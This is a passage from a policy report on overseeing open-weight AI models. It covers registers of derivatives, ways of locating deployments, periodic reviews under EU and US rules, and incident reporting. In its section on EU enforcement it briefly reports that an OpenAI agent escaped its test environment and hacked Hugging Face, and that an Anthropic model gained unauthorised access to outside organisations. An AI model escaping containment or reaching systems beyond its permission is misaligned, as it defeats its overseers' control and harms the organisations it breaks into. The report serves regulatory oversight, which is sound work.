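| High-risk base models and their heavily used derivatives | Probably far fewer | Contacts for the versions most likely to spread a serious flaw | Small derivatives and those that publishers hide |

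Registering every model repository would be badly disproportionate. At ten minutes per entry, registering the existing ones would take about 490,000 hours, or almost 300 years of one person's work. More than 2.5 million of the entries would be for models with fewer than 200 downloads.

A download threshold alone would be cheaper, and a few organisations would do most of the filing. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* attributes 80.22 per cent of the platform's downloads to 50 publishers. But among those publishers' models of known size, 92.48 per cent of downloads were for models with fewer than one billion parameters. The regulator would have thorough records of small search and classification tools, but could miss a dangerous new model in its first month, before its downloads reached the threshold.

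The most sensible register would therefore start with base models in the high-risk tier, however few downloads they have. Developers would file these models before release, and derivatives would be added once they had many users. In the EU, developers must already notify the European Commission about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Those notifications could form the start of the register, though a regulator would have to add smaller models with dangerous capabilities.

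A volunteer who publishes a derivative can't easily tell when it has reached a threshold, so the hosting platform should keep count and notify them. The platform could also register compressed copies automatically under their parent model. Otherwise, thousands of people who had only converted a Qwen model to another format might have to fill in forms. A company such as Cursor, which offers a derivative inside a product without publishing the weights, would file according to its number of customers.

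Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so an annual filing would often arrive after most of that engagement had ended. A deadline of a week or two after a derivative reaches the threshold would be more useful.

The limited register would still miss many small derivatives that together have a wide reach. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 users and people publish 500 versions of a model with weakened safeguards, each with 2,000 users. A million people could be using these versions, and none would be in the register. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit a derivative's downloads to its base model, and a regulator could do the same to see how large the whole family had become. It would then know to search for the smaller versions, even without knowing who made them.

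The register is most useful for reaching publishers who have nothing to hide. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular base model, the regulator could write to the publishers of its main derivatives the same day, and they could warn their users. Without a register, the regulator would have to start with tags that publishers may never have filled in.

Some publishers will say they don't know which model they started from. For a heavily used model, the regulator could compare the weights with those of registered base models. If that didn't identify the parent, the regulator could treat the model as a new base model and require the tests for its tier, which most publishers would find harder than naming the parent.

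## Finding where a model is in use

If researchers found a backdoor in a popular model, a register of derivatives would show who publishes the affected versions, but not which hospitals or banks run them. Many organisations that run a model have never dealt with its developer. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb told congressional investigators it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. Alibaba's sales records would therefore not show this deployment.

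Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, calls it "inherently hard" to measure how widely people have adopted open models. But someone usually has evidence of a deployment, and a regulator can often work out whom to ask.

### Who holds the evidence

How easy it is to find a model in use depends mainly on whose machines it runs on. The last column of the table below gives the usual legal position, which varies by country and industry.

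| Where the model runs | Who has evidence | What they know | Can a regulator demand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At an inference provider | The provider | The customer, the model and the amount of use | Usually in an investigation; routine reports would need a specific law |
| On rented cloud machines | The cloud company and its customer | The cloud company knows the customer and the hardware, but often not the model | As above, though the customer is the better source |
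| On a firm's own servers | The firm | Everything, if it keeps good records | Yes in closely regulated fields such as banking; elsewhere mainly in an investigation |
| Inside a product that doesn't name its model | The product's maker and its suppliers | The model and the number of customers | Yes if the product falls under safety or AI rules |
| On a personal device | The owner | Often only the name of an app | In practice, only with a search warrant |

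Some deployments fit more than one row. Cursor's customers didn't know that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, but Moonshot said that Cursor had accessed the base model through Fireworks. A regulator with the power to question Fireworks might have learned that Cursor was using Kimi without inspecting Cursor's traffic.

A model is harder to detect when a firm runs it on its own servers. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, runs a heavily retrained version of Qwen entirely on its own infrastructure. The public knows this because a spokesperson told reporters, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

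Under EU law, the European Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, and national authorities can demand documents about a high-risk AI system. But an authority has to know that a system exists before it can ask for the documents, so these powers don't produce a list of deployments.

The United States has fewer means of finding where a model is in use. In 2024 NTIA said the federal government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks from open-weight models. It recommended collecting evidence about how people use models after release, and requiring transparency where appropriate.

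### Why deployers' own records are incomplete

A regulator that finds the right organisation may still get a poor answer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), prepared for NIST, the US standards agency, describes the obstacles organisations face in monitoring AI systems already in use. It draws on three workshops held in 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, companies and universities, and a review of 87 papers. It deliberately excludes the measurement of adoption, but its findings are relevant here because a regulator would depend on the records these organisations keep.

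Employers don't always know which AI tools their staff use. Staff with access to approved tools sometimes use personal accounts instead, and one participant described the problem as "not knowing who's using what systems where". When a system runs across many machines, its logs are scattered and hard to combine.

Information gets lost between companies too. A developer doesn't know how people use its model unless a deployer monitors this and passes the information on. A company that buys an application often can't see what the application does with its data. One participant pointed out that there are no web standards for discovering which sites use AI, or which models they use.

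Even a deployer with good records may be unable or unwilling to share them. Activity logs can contain personal data that the deployer can't legally share without consent, and its contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. Companies also have little reason to volunteer information that makes them look bad.

Rao and colleagues worked from notes of anonymous remarks, so they can show that these problems exist but not how common they are. Still, the list suggests that a regulator should start with a few facts that a deployer can report without handing over logs: which model it runs, what it uses the model for and who is responsible.

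### What inference marketplaces can measure

The most detailed public data on use come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. It publishes the number of tokens each model processes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reconstructed a weekly series from 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's pages and, for the last 22 weeks, the site's official data service. Traffic rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026.

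At that rate, studies go out of date quickly. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, which OpenRouter now handles in less than five days.

Open-weight models' share of use also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or money. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) cites an estimate that these models process about 48 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, but finds that they earn about 15 per cent of the money. If both figures describe the same traffic, a token from a closed model costs about five times as much on average.

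Neither figure counts deployments. About half of the tokens that OpenRouter sorts by purpose go to programming. A coding agent could use more tokens in a night than a small clinic's letter-writing tool uses in a year, but the clinic would matter more to a health regulator. Rarely used models can also be missing from the data. For example, *The ATOM Report* relied on OpenRouter figures for only the ten most used open models each month.

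OpenRouter's traffic doesn't seem to be the "representative cross-section" of language model use that *State of AI* describes. OpenRouter suits customers who want to switch easily between models and don't mind paying a small fee. Its figures don't include people who run a model on a laptop or companies that deal directly with another provider. They presumably also exclude Airbnb's assistant, which uses customised models.

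A regulator could get more useful data by asking every large inference provider how many customers use each model, and in which industries. These totals would show roughly how many organisations depend on a model without revealing any prompts.

### Scanning the internet for model servers

A model server is a program that loads a model and answers requests over a network. Some owners leave theirs open to the internet, often by mistake. A scanner sends a short request to many internet addresses and records which ones reply as a known server program would. Some model servers also list the models they have available.

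Scanning is cheap and needs no one's cooperation. But a regulator should record only what a server shows to any visitor, because trying passwords or using a stranger's model could break computer-misuse laws. The results also need careful interpretation, because one company may run 500 servers, some servers are decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers, and an owner can give a model any name.

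A single scan always misses some servers. Two scans allow a better estimate, using a method called capture-recapture that biologists developed for counting animals. Suppose the first scan finds 12,000 servers and the second finds 9,000, with 1,800 servers in both:

estimated total = first scan × second scan ÷ servers in both

12,000 × 9,000 ÷ 1,800 = 60,000

The second scan found 1,800 of the 12,000 servers that the first had found, or 15 per cent. If it also found 15 per cent of the servers that the first had missed, its 9,000 servers are 15 per cent of the total, which makes the total 60,000. Together the scans found 19,200 different servers, so they missed about 40,800.

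The random error is small, about 2,300 either way at the 95 per cent confidence level. Wrong assumptions can cause much larger errors. The method assumes that the same servers were online during both scans and that the scanner recognised each one the second time. If 600 servers found in both scans had changed their internet addresses in between, the true overlap would be 2,400 and the correct estimate 45,000. The estimate is too low when both scans look in the same obvious places, because they find many of the same easy targets and the overlap is too large.

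The method also can't count servers that no scan can reach. A server behind a company's firewall can't appear in either scan, so it doesn't affect any of the three numbers in the formula. The estimate of 60,000 therefore covers only servers exposed to the internet, and the total is larger by an unknown number.

The hidden servers are probably more important, since a careful bank or hospital wouldn't leave its server open to strangers. IANS gives an extreme example from Chinese military procurement records, a project that would use four Chinese companies' models on a network with no internet connection. No scan would find that system, but the buyer had described it in a procurement document.

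### What companies report when someone asks

A survey can cover models that run behind a firewall. Suppose a statistical office questions a random sample of 1,000 firms in a country with 500,000, and 80 say they run an open-weight model. The office would estimate that 40,000 firms in the country run one, with a margin of error of about 8,400.

But people can report only what they know. If another 92 firms in the sample use a product with an open-weight model inside without realising it, the estimate should be 86,000. That mistake is more than five times the margin of error, and a larger sample wouldn't correct it. Before an outsider identified Composer 2's base model, most of Cursor's customers would have unknowingly given the wrong answer.

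Two committees of the US House of Representatives questioned fewer companies in much more depth. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, investigated American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published their joint report on 20 November. Over seven months, the committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They also reviewed the companies' internal evaluation records and consulted AI developers, security executives and federal agencies.

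Airbnb said one of its customised Qwen models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash thought it might need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but that it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

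DoorDash counted a deployment as non-trivial if it cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. This threshold sensibly excludes brief experiments, but it is a poor measure of risk. A small model that ranks job applicants could cost less than $5,000 and still affect thousands of people. A regulator that wants comparable answers would have to set the definition itself, preferably based on what the model does.

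The chairmen concluded that American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. Their evidence is better for the second claim than for the first. They describe the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive", and Cursor's use of Kimi was already public when they first wrote to Anysphere, so these examples can't show how common the practice is.

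According to the report, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the leading platform over the preceding year, but downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Airbnb also told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", which could be true even with 80,000 exchanges a day on Qwen.

The chairmen also had a policy to promote, an American open-weight initiative, which *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists among their 12 recommendations. Their investigation covered only Chinese models, whereas a safety regulator would need to find a dangerous model wherever it came from.

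Even so, the committees obtained facts that no scan or marketplace could have supplied, because they asked direct questions and could subpoena companies that refused to answer. But examining three companies took seven months, so a regulator that wanted to cover thousands would need a short standard form.

### Four duties that would reveal deployments

A law could make some of this information available routinely:

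| Duty | What it would reveal | Cost | Intrusion on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering high-risk uses | Sensitive uses on any machine, if deployers are honest | Moderate for those who must register, nothing for others | Low, because an entry describes a system and not the people it affects |
| Public-sector inventories | Government uses only | Low, because agencies can require their staff to report | Low, though police and intelligence uses may need a confidential list |
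| Disclosing the underlying model | Products and services offered to others | Low if suppliers pass the information on | Low for users, but companies may regard it as a trade secret |
| Keeping provider records | Use at inference providers and, less reliably, on rented machines | Low per customer, but providers have many customers | High if records include prompts, moderate if they don't |

The EU's AI Act will require developers of most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to register them in an EU database. Public authorities that use such systems will also have to register. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules until December 2027. Private deployers are generally exempt, so the database will list a recruitment tool but not the companies that use it. The Act also doesn't require an entry to name the underlying model. Adding that field would make the database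 far more useful when someone finds a flaw in a model.

Public-sector inventories are the easiest duty to introduce, and US federal agencies already publish lists of their AI uses every year. But an annual list can miss a tool that an agency adds and removes between editions. In September 2026 the website of the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and notices, offered a search tool that ran on Qwen, according to AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026). 凤凰网's *外媒：美政府网站被发现使用中国AI模型提供搜索* (2026) reported that the tool went offline at about the time people began posting about it on social media, and that it wasn't clear when the site had introduced it. Experts thought the tool probably posed no security risk, since it helped people browse public comments. If agencies had kept an inventory that named each model, and updated it with every change,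 officials could have seen at once when the site introduced the tool.

Three people told Reuters that Trump administration officials had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, though it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. The aim was to discourage use of these models without restricting it. The requirement would not help find deployments of models from outside China, and companies would have a reason to interpret it as narrowly as they can because it is meant to embarrass them.

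The House chairmen's "AI bill of materials" is more promising because it would help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins. If every supplier passed the list on, a hospital that heard about a flaw in a model could check its software for that model. The list should name the original model even after heavy retraining, as in Thomson Reuters' case, because the retrained version may have inherited the flaw.

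Since 2024, China's internet regulator has required public-facing generative AI applications to display the name and filing number of the registered model they use. The rule does not cover models that a company runs only for its own staff.

Deployers can pass on only what they know, so some proposals start with the hosting platforms. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests that the US Commerce Department could use an existing executive order on technology supply chains to require documents about each model's origin. This would give deployers better information but wouldn't show where they run the models.

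Provider records would let a regulator find many deployments quickly, but they intrude most on privacy. Leaving out the prompts reduces the intrusion but doesn't eliminate it. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of a system's activities can help outsiders identify its user. In many cases the regulator wouldn't need the records. If it found a backdoor, for example, it could require inference providers to forward a warning to every customer of the affected model, without learning who the customers were. It would need names only if it had to check that particular deployers had acted.

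Strict record-keeping could also push some customers to run models on their own machines, where the models would be harder to find. Because of this risk and the loss of privacy, a regulator should begin with inventories, forwarded warnings and model disclosure, and reserve registration for high-risk uses.

### Why uses are easier to register than copies

Suppose a hospital downloads a model to draft discharge letters. It installs the model on 40 servers and backs up each server twice, so it has 120 copies. That number changes whenever the hospital adds a server or deletes a backup, so a register of copies would be out of date within days. No inspector could verify the register, because copying leaves no trace that an outsider can check. The register would also include copies on backup disks, which affect no one.

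The hospital still has only one use to register, with a purpose, a known address and a person responsible for it. Doctors and patients see the letters, and health inspectors already have reasons to visit. The hospital needs to update the entry only when it changes the model or its purpose, not when it doubles its servers or moves the model to a cloud company.

Deployers would have reasons to register. A registered hospital would receive warnings about flaws in its model, while an unregistered one would risk a penalty if an employee or patient reported the system. The regulator would only have to prove that the hospital had used the model for a listed purpose without registering, not that the model had caused harm.

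The burden would be manageable if the list of high-risk uses stayed short. If a country had 20,000 such uses and each took half an hour to register, registering them all would take 10,000 hours, spread across thousands of organisations. Registering every model repository on Hugging Face would take about 49 times as long. If 3 per cent of the registered uses depended on a flawed base model or one of its derivatives, the regulator would have 600 deployers to contact, and could start with those whose systems affect patients or critical services.

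Criminals would not declare their use of a model, so a register of declared uses would miss them. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to the House chairmen's report. The banks' own defences had a better chance of detecting the attack, because an attacker can hide the model but still has to enter the bank's network.

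## Periodic review of high-risk models

A regulator that has tested a model, traced its derivatives and found its main deployments knows how dangerous the model looked at the time. A periodic review can show whether that assessment still holds, but it is expensive, so regulators should reserve it for models in the highest-risk tier.

Paying to retest an open-weight model can seem pointless because the file that people download in December is identical to the one the developer tested in January.

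### What changes when the weights don't

One reason to review high-risk models periodically is that people learn to do more with the same weights. For example, the report on GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks came out about two months after the model's release.

Cheaper computing has a similar effect. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5 per cent of attempts. Someone who can afford only one attempt will probably fail, but with 50 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is:

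1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 per cent

This works only if the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded, which is usually easy when the task is to break into a computer. New agent software, which lets a model run programs and correct its own mistakes, can also make each attempt more likely to succeed.

The ways people use a model change too. Some derivatives lack the original's safeguards, and a model that only hobbyists ran in its first month may be sorting hospital referrals a year later. Tse and colleagues note that changing where and how people run a model can alter its risk significantly even if its capabilities stay the same. Public defences can also improve if software makers fix the kinds of flaw a model is good at finding, or get worse if a country stops checking orders for synthetic DNA.

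The baseline for marginal risk also changes, usually in the developer's favour. NTIA pointed out in 2024 that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Once a small new model can do what a large old one does, the old one adds little risk. A review can then release its developer from the heavier duties and remove the model from the top tier, which would otherwise only grow.

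### Schedules in EU and American rules

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed review schedules, including two for models with systemic risk. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

A developer uses a Model Report to explain why a particular model's risks are acceptable. If the model is among the developer's most capable on the market, the developer must send an updated report at least every six months to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Every 12 months, the developer must also assess its framework, meaning its general procedures for assessing and reducing risk, and record any occasions when it did not follow them.

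A developer must update a Model Report ahead of schedule if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include new tools, more computing for each answer, a change in how people use the model, better testing methods, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. The developer must finish the new assessment before releasing a changed version of the model.

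The six-month rule has exceptions that suit hosted models better than open ones. The rule stops applying once a model is no longer among its developer's most capable, and a developer can skip an update if it will release a more capable model within a month. A company that hosts its models can move customers to the new one and switch off the old one, but users of an open-weight model may keep the old version for years. The updates can therefore stop while a model is still in wide use.

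A developer can also skip the update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed. The developer of an open-weight model might claim this every six months because the weights are the same. But under the Code, access to additional tools can be a material change, so the claim is weak whenever useful new agent software has appeared. The AI Office should ask for test results that support the claim.

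American state laws are less specific. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act will also require an annual review once it takes effect. These reviews concern a company's procedures, so a developer could complete one every year without retesting a model it has already published. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, shows that one framework can serve both, but adopting such a framework doesn't give California a right to have a particular model retested.

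| Schedule | What the developer reviews | After an open-weight release | After the developer stops supporting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, every six months | One model's risks | Applies while the model is among the developer's most capable | Usually lapses once a successor is out, though major changes still require an update |
| EU Code, every 12 months | The developer's procedures | Applies | Continues, but need not include new tests of the old model |
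| EU AI Act, no fixed interval | One model's documentation | Applies to every systemic-risk model | Continues through the model's lifecycle, which has no obvious end for published weights |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, every year | The developer's procedures | Applies, without new tests of the published model | The same, as long as the company is still a large developer |

A developer that does not follow the Code has no automatic six-month review date, but it must convince the Commission that its own method is adequate.

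### One review, step by step

These rules mostly cover what developers must report, and a regulator still needs a way to check those reports. A workable procedure might take about eight weeks for Heron, a hypothetical open-weight model in the top tier because of its hacking capabilities.

The regulator begins by requesting the current Model Report and a list of changes since the last one. It should also ask for raw test material, because a summary can hide a poor test. Under the Code, a report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The developer's list of conditions under which its safety case would fail is probably the most useful part of the file. The Code requires the developer to write this list before release, so a reviewer can check whether any of the conditions has come true.

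The regulator next tests the model. Because the weights are public, it can run the tests on its own copy without the developer's permission, after comparing hashes to confirm that the copy matches the original. It should start by repeating the old tests with the old software. If Heron solved 36 per cent of 200 hacking challenges before release, it should solve about 36 per cent again, and a very different score would mean something is wrong with the test. The regulator then repeats the challenges with the best current software and the best available methods for drawing out Heron's abilities. Because the weights are identical, any real improvement must come from the new software and methods. The cause would be harder to identify with a hosted model, which the developer may have altered in the meantime.

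A small improvement may be due to chance. Suppose the score rises by 6 points to 42 per cent. If the regulator ran each challenge only once, the margin of error on the difference would be almost 10 points at the 95 per cent confidence level. Running each challenge ten times would reduce the margin to about 3 points. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) compiles practices that help make results reproducible, from the design of a test to its documentation. Good documentation is especially important for periodic review because a different team may have to repeat the test six months later.

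The regulator can't test every derivative. If Heron has 4,000 of them, the regulator could examine the most popular ones, any that people have complained about, and 60 chosen at random. If 5 per cent of the derivatives had a serious fault, the random sample would have about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that a fault is not common, but as many as 200 derivatives could still have it. To find a rare and deliberately dangerous version, the regulator would have to rely more on complaints and targeted searches.

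To review deployments, the regulator could select 20 high-risk uses from its register and ask each deployer which version it runs, what it connects the model to and what has gone wrong. Private misuse will not appear in these answers. Tse and colleagues suggest looking at how people abuse comparable hosted models and assuming that some do the same with downloaded ones. In the EU, national authorities would have to do much of the work with deployers, and many were not ready. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reported that by March only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, which was due in August 2025.

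At the end of the review, the regulator decides whether Heron stays in its tier, moves to another or needs immediate action. It should publish a short explanation, so that deployers know whether to change anything and other regulators don't have to repeat the work. It also sets the date of the next review and lists the events that would bring it forward.

### Setting the interval

How soon to review a model again depends mainly on how close it is to a dangerous level and how fast it is getting there. The regulator can make a rough estimate from test scores:

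months until the limit ≈ (limit − current score) ÷ monthly rise

Suppose the regulator has set a limit of 60 per cent on the hacking challenges, and better tools have been raising the scores of similar models by 2 points a month. For Heron at release, that gives:

(60 − 36) ÷ 2 = 12 months

The regulator should test Heron again before the full 12 months pass, to allow for uneven progress and leave time to act before the model reaches the limit. Half the estimate, or six months, is a reasonable first interval. For later intervals, the regulator can use the rise in Heron's own score since the previous test. If a model is dangerous in more than one field, the regulator should calculate a date for each field and choose the earliest.

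Six months is also a sensible maximum interval for this tier, because it is close to the lag between the best closed and open-weight models in cyber capabilities. NTIA calls this kind of lag the "policymaking runway". In that time, open-weight models could gain roughly the abilities that closed models had at the last review, and the comparison made then would no longer be much use.

Some changes should bring a review forward. NTIA recommended in 2024 that the government choose indicators for each risk in advance, along with a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. For Heron, the regulator could bring the review forward if new software raised the hacking score by at least 5 points, a derivative with weakened safeguards reached 100,000 users, or electricity companies began to use the model in their control rooms. Reviewers could not keep up if every new tool led to a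 full review. The Code allows for lighter tests at set points in a model's life, and a regulator could similarly use a quick automated test to decide whether a tool deserves more attention.

### A two-year calendar

With these rules, Heron's first two years might look like this:

| Month | Event | Hacking score | Next full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer publishes Heron after a worst-case test, and the regulator keeps a copy | 36% | Month 6 |
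| 2 | The regulator briefly checks the first derivatives | No new test | Month 6 |
| 6 | First full review | 42% | Month 12 |
| 9 | Free agent software appears, and the regulator repeats only the hacking tests | 50% | Month 11 |
| 11 | Second full review | 51% | Month 17 |
| 12 | The developer assesses its framework under the Code | No new test | Month 17 |
| 14 | The developer releases a successor and stops supporting Heron | No new test | Month 17 |
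| 17 | Third full review, using the regulator's own copy | 52% | None, because Heron moves to a lower tier |
| 24 | The regulator checks that it can still reach Heron's main deployers | No new test | None |

The check in month 2 is early because interest in a new open model fades quickly, so many of the first derivatives should exist by then. At the review in month 6, Heron's score has risen by 1 point a month. At that rate, it would reach the limit in 18 months. Half of that is nine months, so the six-month maximum applies.

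With the new software, Heron's score rises by 8 points in three months. At that pace it would reach the limit in less than four more months, so the regulator moves the next full review from month 12 to month 11. By then the score has almost stopped rising, and the regulator returns to a six-month interval between reviews.

By month 17, newer open-weight models score 58 per cent, so Heron adds little to what people can already do. Moving Heron to a lower tier is reasonable only if the newer models are under full review. Otherwise the regulator would be relaxing its oversight of Heron because of more dangerous models that it had overlooked.

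The Code alone would not have required the last review. Heron stopped being one of its developer's most capable models when the successor came out in month 14, so the six-month updates were no longer due.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now impose fines, demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, thought the document was less simple than its title, "Simple request for information", suggests. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, which could alert reviewers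 to changes that a developer has not reported.

*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 developers received requests. The questions on copyright and transparency were aimed especially at developers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. These requests resemble the first step of a periodic review because they did not depend on an incident.

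The questions about security followed incidents in the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, describes how the AI Office sent formal requests after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. If large companies under public pressure disclosed too little, a regulator should specify exactly what a review file must contain.

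Enforcement has also been slow compared with a six-month review cycle. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says the first formal cases against the two companies could open in December or slip into January, at least five months after OpenAI's agents broke out in July.

Part of the difficulty is whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, a legal question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This question doesn't arise for published weights, because the European Commission counts a download as one way of placing a model on the market. But the publicly known investigations concern incidents at two companies known mainly for hosted models. They are evidence that the AI Office will pursue missing information, but they don't show that it can review an open-weight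 model on schedule.

### How reviews fail, and how to notice

The easiest way for a developer to meet a deadline is to resubmit its last report with a new date. The Code lets developers reuse assessments that are still appropriate, so repeated text is a warning sign only when it covers things that must have changed, such as the number of derivatives or the software used in the tests. A regulator can compare two reports automatically and ask for fresh samples of test answers. It can also ask a question that needs a new answer each time, such as which three derivatives had the most downloads last month.

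A new report can still rely on outdated tests. Signs of this include nearly every model getting full marks, or the developer still comparing its model with rivals from two years ago or running it with software that few people still use. Leaked test questions are a smaller problem for the original weights, which don't change after release, but someone may have trained a derivative on the answers. The rules can become outdated too. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to update it regularly, for example every two years, in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

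Abandoned models are harder to deal with because the person who should answer the regulator's letter may no longer work on the model, or the company may have closed. Early signs include unanswered questions on the model's page and emails to the contact address that bounce. The Code requires developers to keep their documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, but a bankrupt company may not keep it. The regulator should therefore collect what it needs at release, including the weights, their hashes, the test instructions and the raw results. It could then continue the reviews itself and ask the inference provider that serves the model to the most customers to share the cost, since that provider still earns money from the model and can pass warnings on to those customers.

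Some developers exist but don't reply to the regulator, especially if they are abroad. In this tier they must still have a representative in the EU, so the regulator has someone to contact. It is a warning sign if the representative confirms receipt of every letter but never answers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but it may be hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe.

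With open weights, the regulator can test the model, sample its derivatives and question European deployers without the developer's help. It would still lack facts that only the developer knows, such as what was in the training data. If the developer refuses to answer, the regulator should assume the worst plausible answer when it chooses the model's tier and review interval. This gives honest developers a reason to reply, since a good answer could mean fewer reviews.

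The last problem is a shortage of qualified reviewers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. If a full review takes 24 person-weeks, a narrow retest six and a brief check two, Heron's three full reviews, one retest and one check in the first 17 months would take 80 person-weeks. If 36 people each worked 44 weeks a year and spent half their time on such reviews, they could handle about 20 models like Heron over two years, and that total would have to include hosted models.

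An overloaded office might still meet all its deadlines, so punctuality is a poor measure of review quality. Better warning signs are that every review ends with the same decision or that reviewers rarely run their own tests. If the top tier grew to 40 models without new staff, the regulator would do better to review the 20 most dangerous properly and reopen the other files only when something happened than to approve 40 reports that nobody had time to check.

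## Incident-triggered review of lower-risk models

Most open-weight models are not dangerous enough to justify a review every six months. A regulator can instead review one only when a reported incident meets a preset condition. This takes very few resources while nothing goes wrong, but the regulator depends on other people to notice a problem, connect it with a model and report it.

A hypothetical case shows how oversight of lower-risk models can fail. Wren is a small open-weight model in the lowest risk tier. A volunteer fine-tunes it to summarise official forms and publishes the result as Wren-Forms. A city council in the EU downloads Wren-Forms and uses it to build a system that recommends whether applicants should get housing benefit. After five months, a caseworker notices that the system recommends refusal unusually often for applicants from one ethnic minority.

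### What counts as an incident, and how fast someone must report it

The EU's AI Act currently defines a serious incident as any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the harms in the first row below (text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). "Indirectly" matters for the council because its staff made the final decisions and the system only advised them.

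| Rules | What counts | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for infrastructure or for unlawful harm across several countries, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
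| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers of systemic-risk models that follow the Code | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
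| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly the same as California | Developers above the same compute threshold | 72 hours |

EU law forbids ethnic discrimination in social benefits, so the council's case would probably count under Article 73. It would fall far short of California's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The part of California's definition about stolen or tampered weights also hardly applies to open-weight models, because a developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence has authorised everyone to copy and change them.

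These deadlines are short, but most start when someone becomes aware of the incident. If the council's system began to discriminate in January and the caseworker noticed in June, the council could report two weeks later and be on time. A shorter deadline would not have helped the applicants the council refused in the spring.

A short deadline helps when other organisations use the same model and need a warning. The EU rules make it workable by allowing an incomplete first report. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers that follow the Code then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident. They send a final report within 60 days after that. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the two-day deadline for reporting infrastructure disruptions applies even if the developer only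 reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption.

### Who has to report

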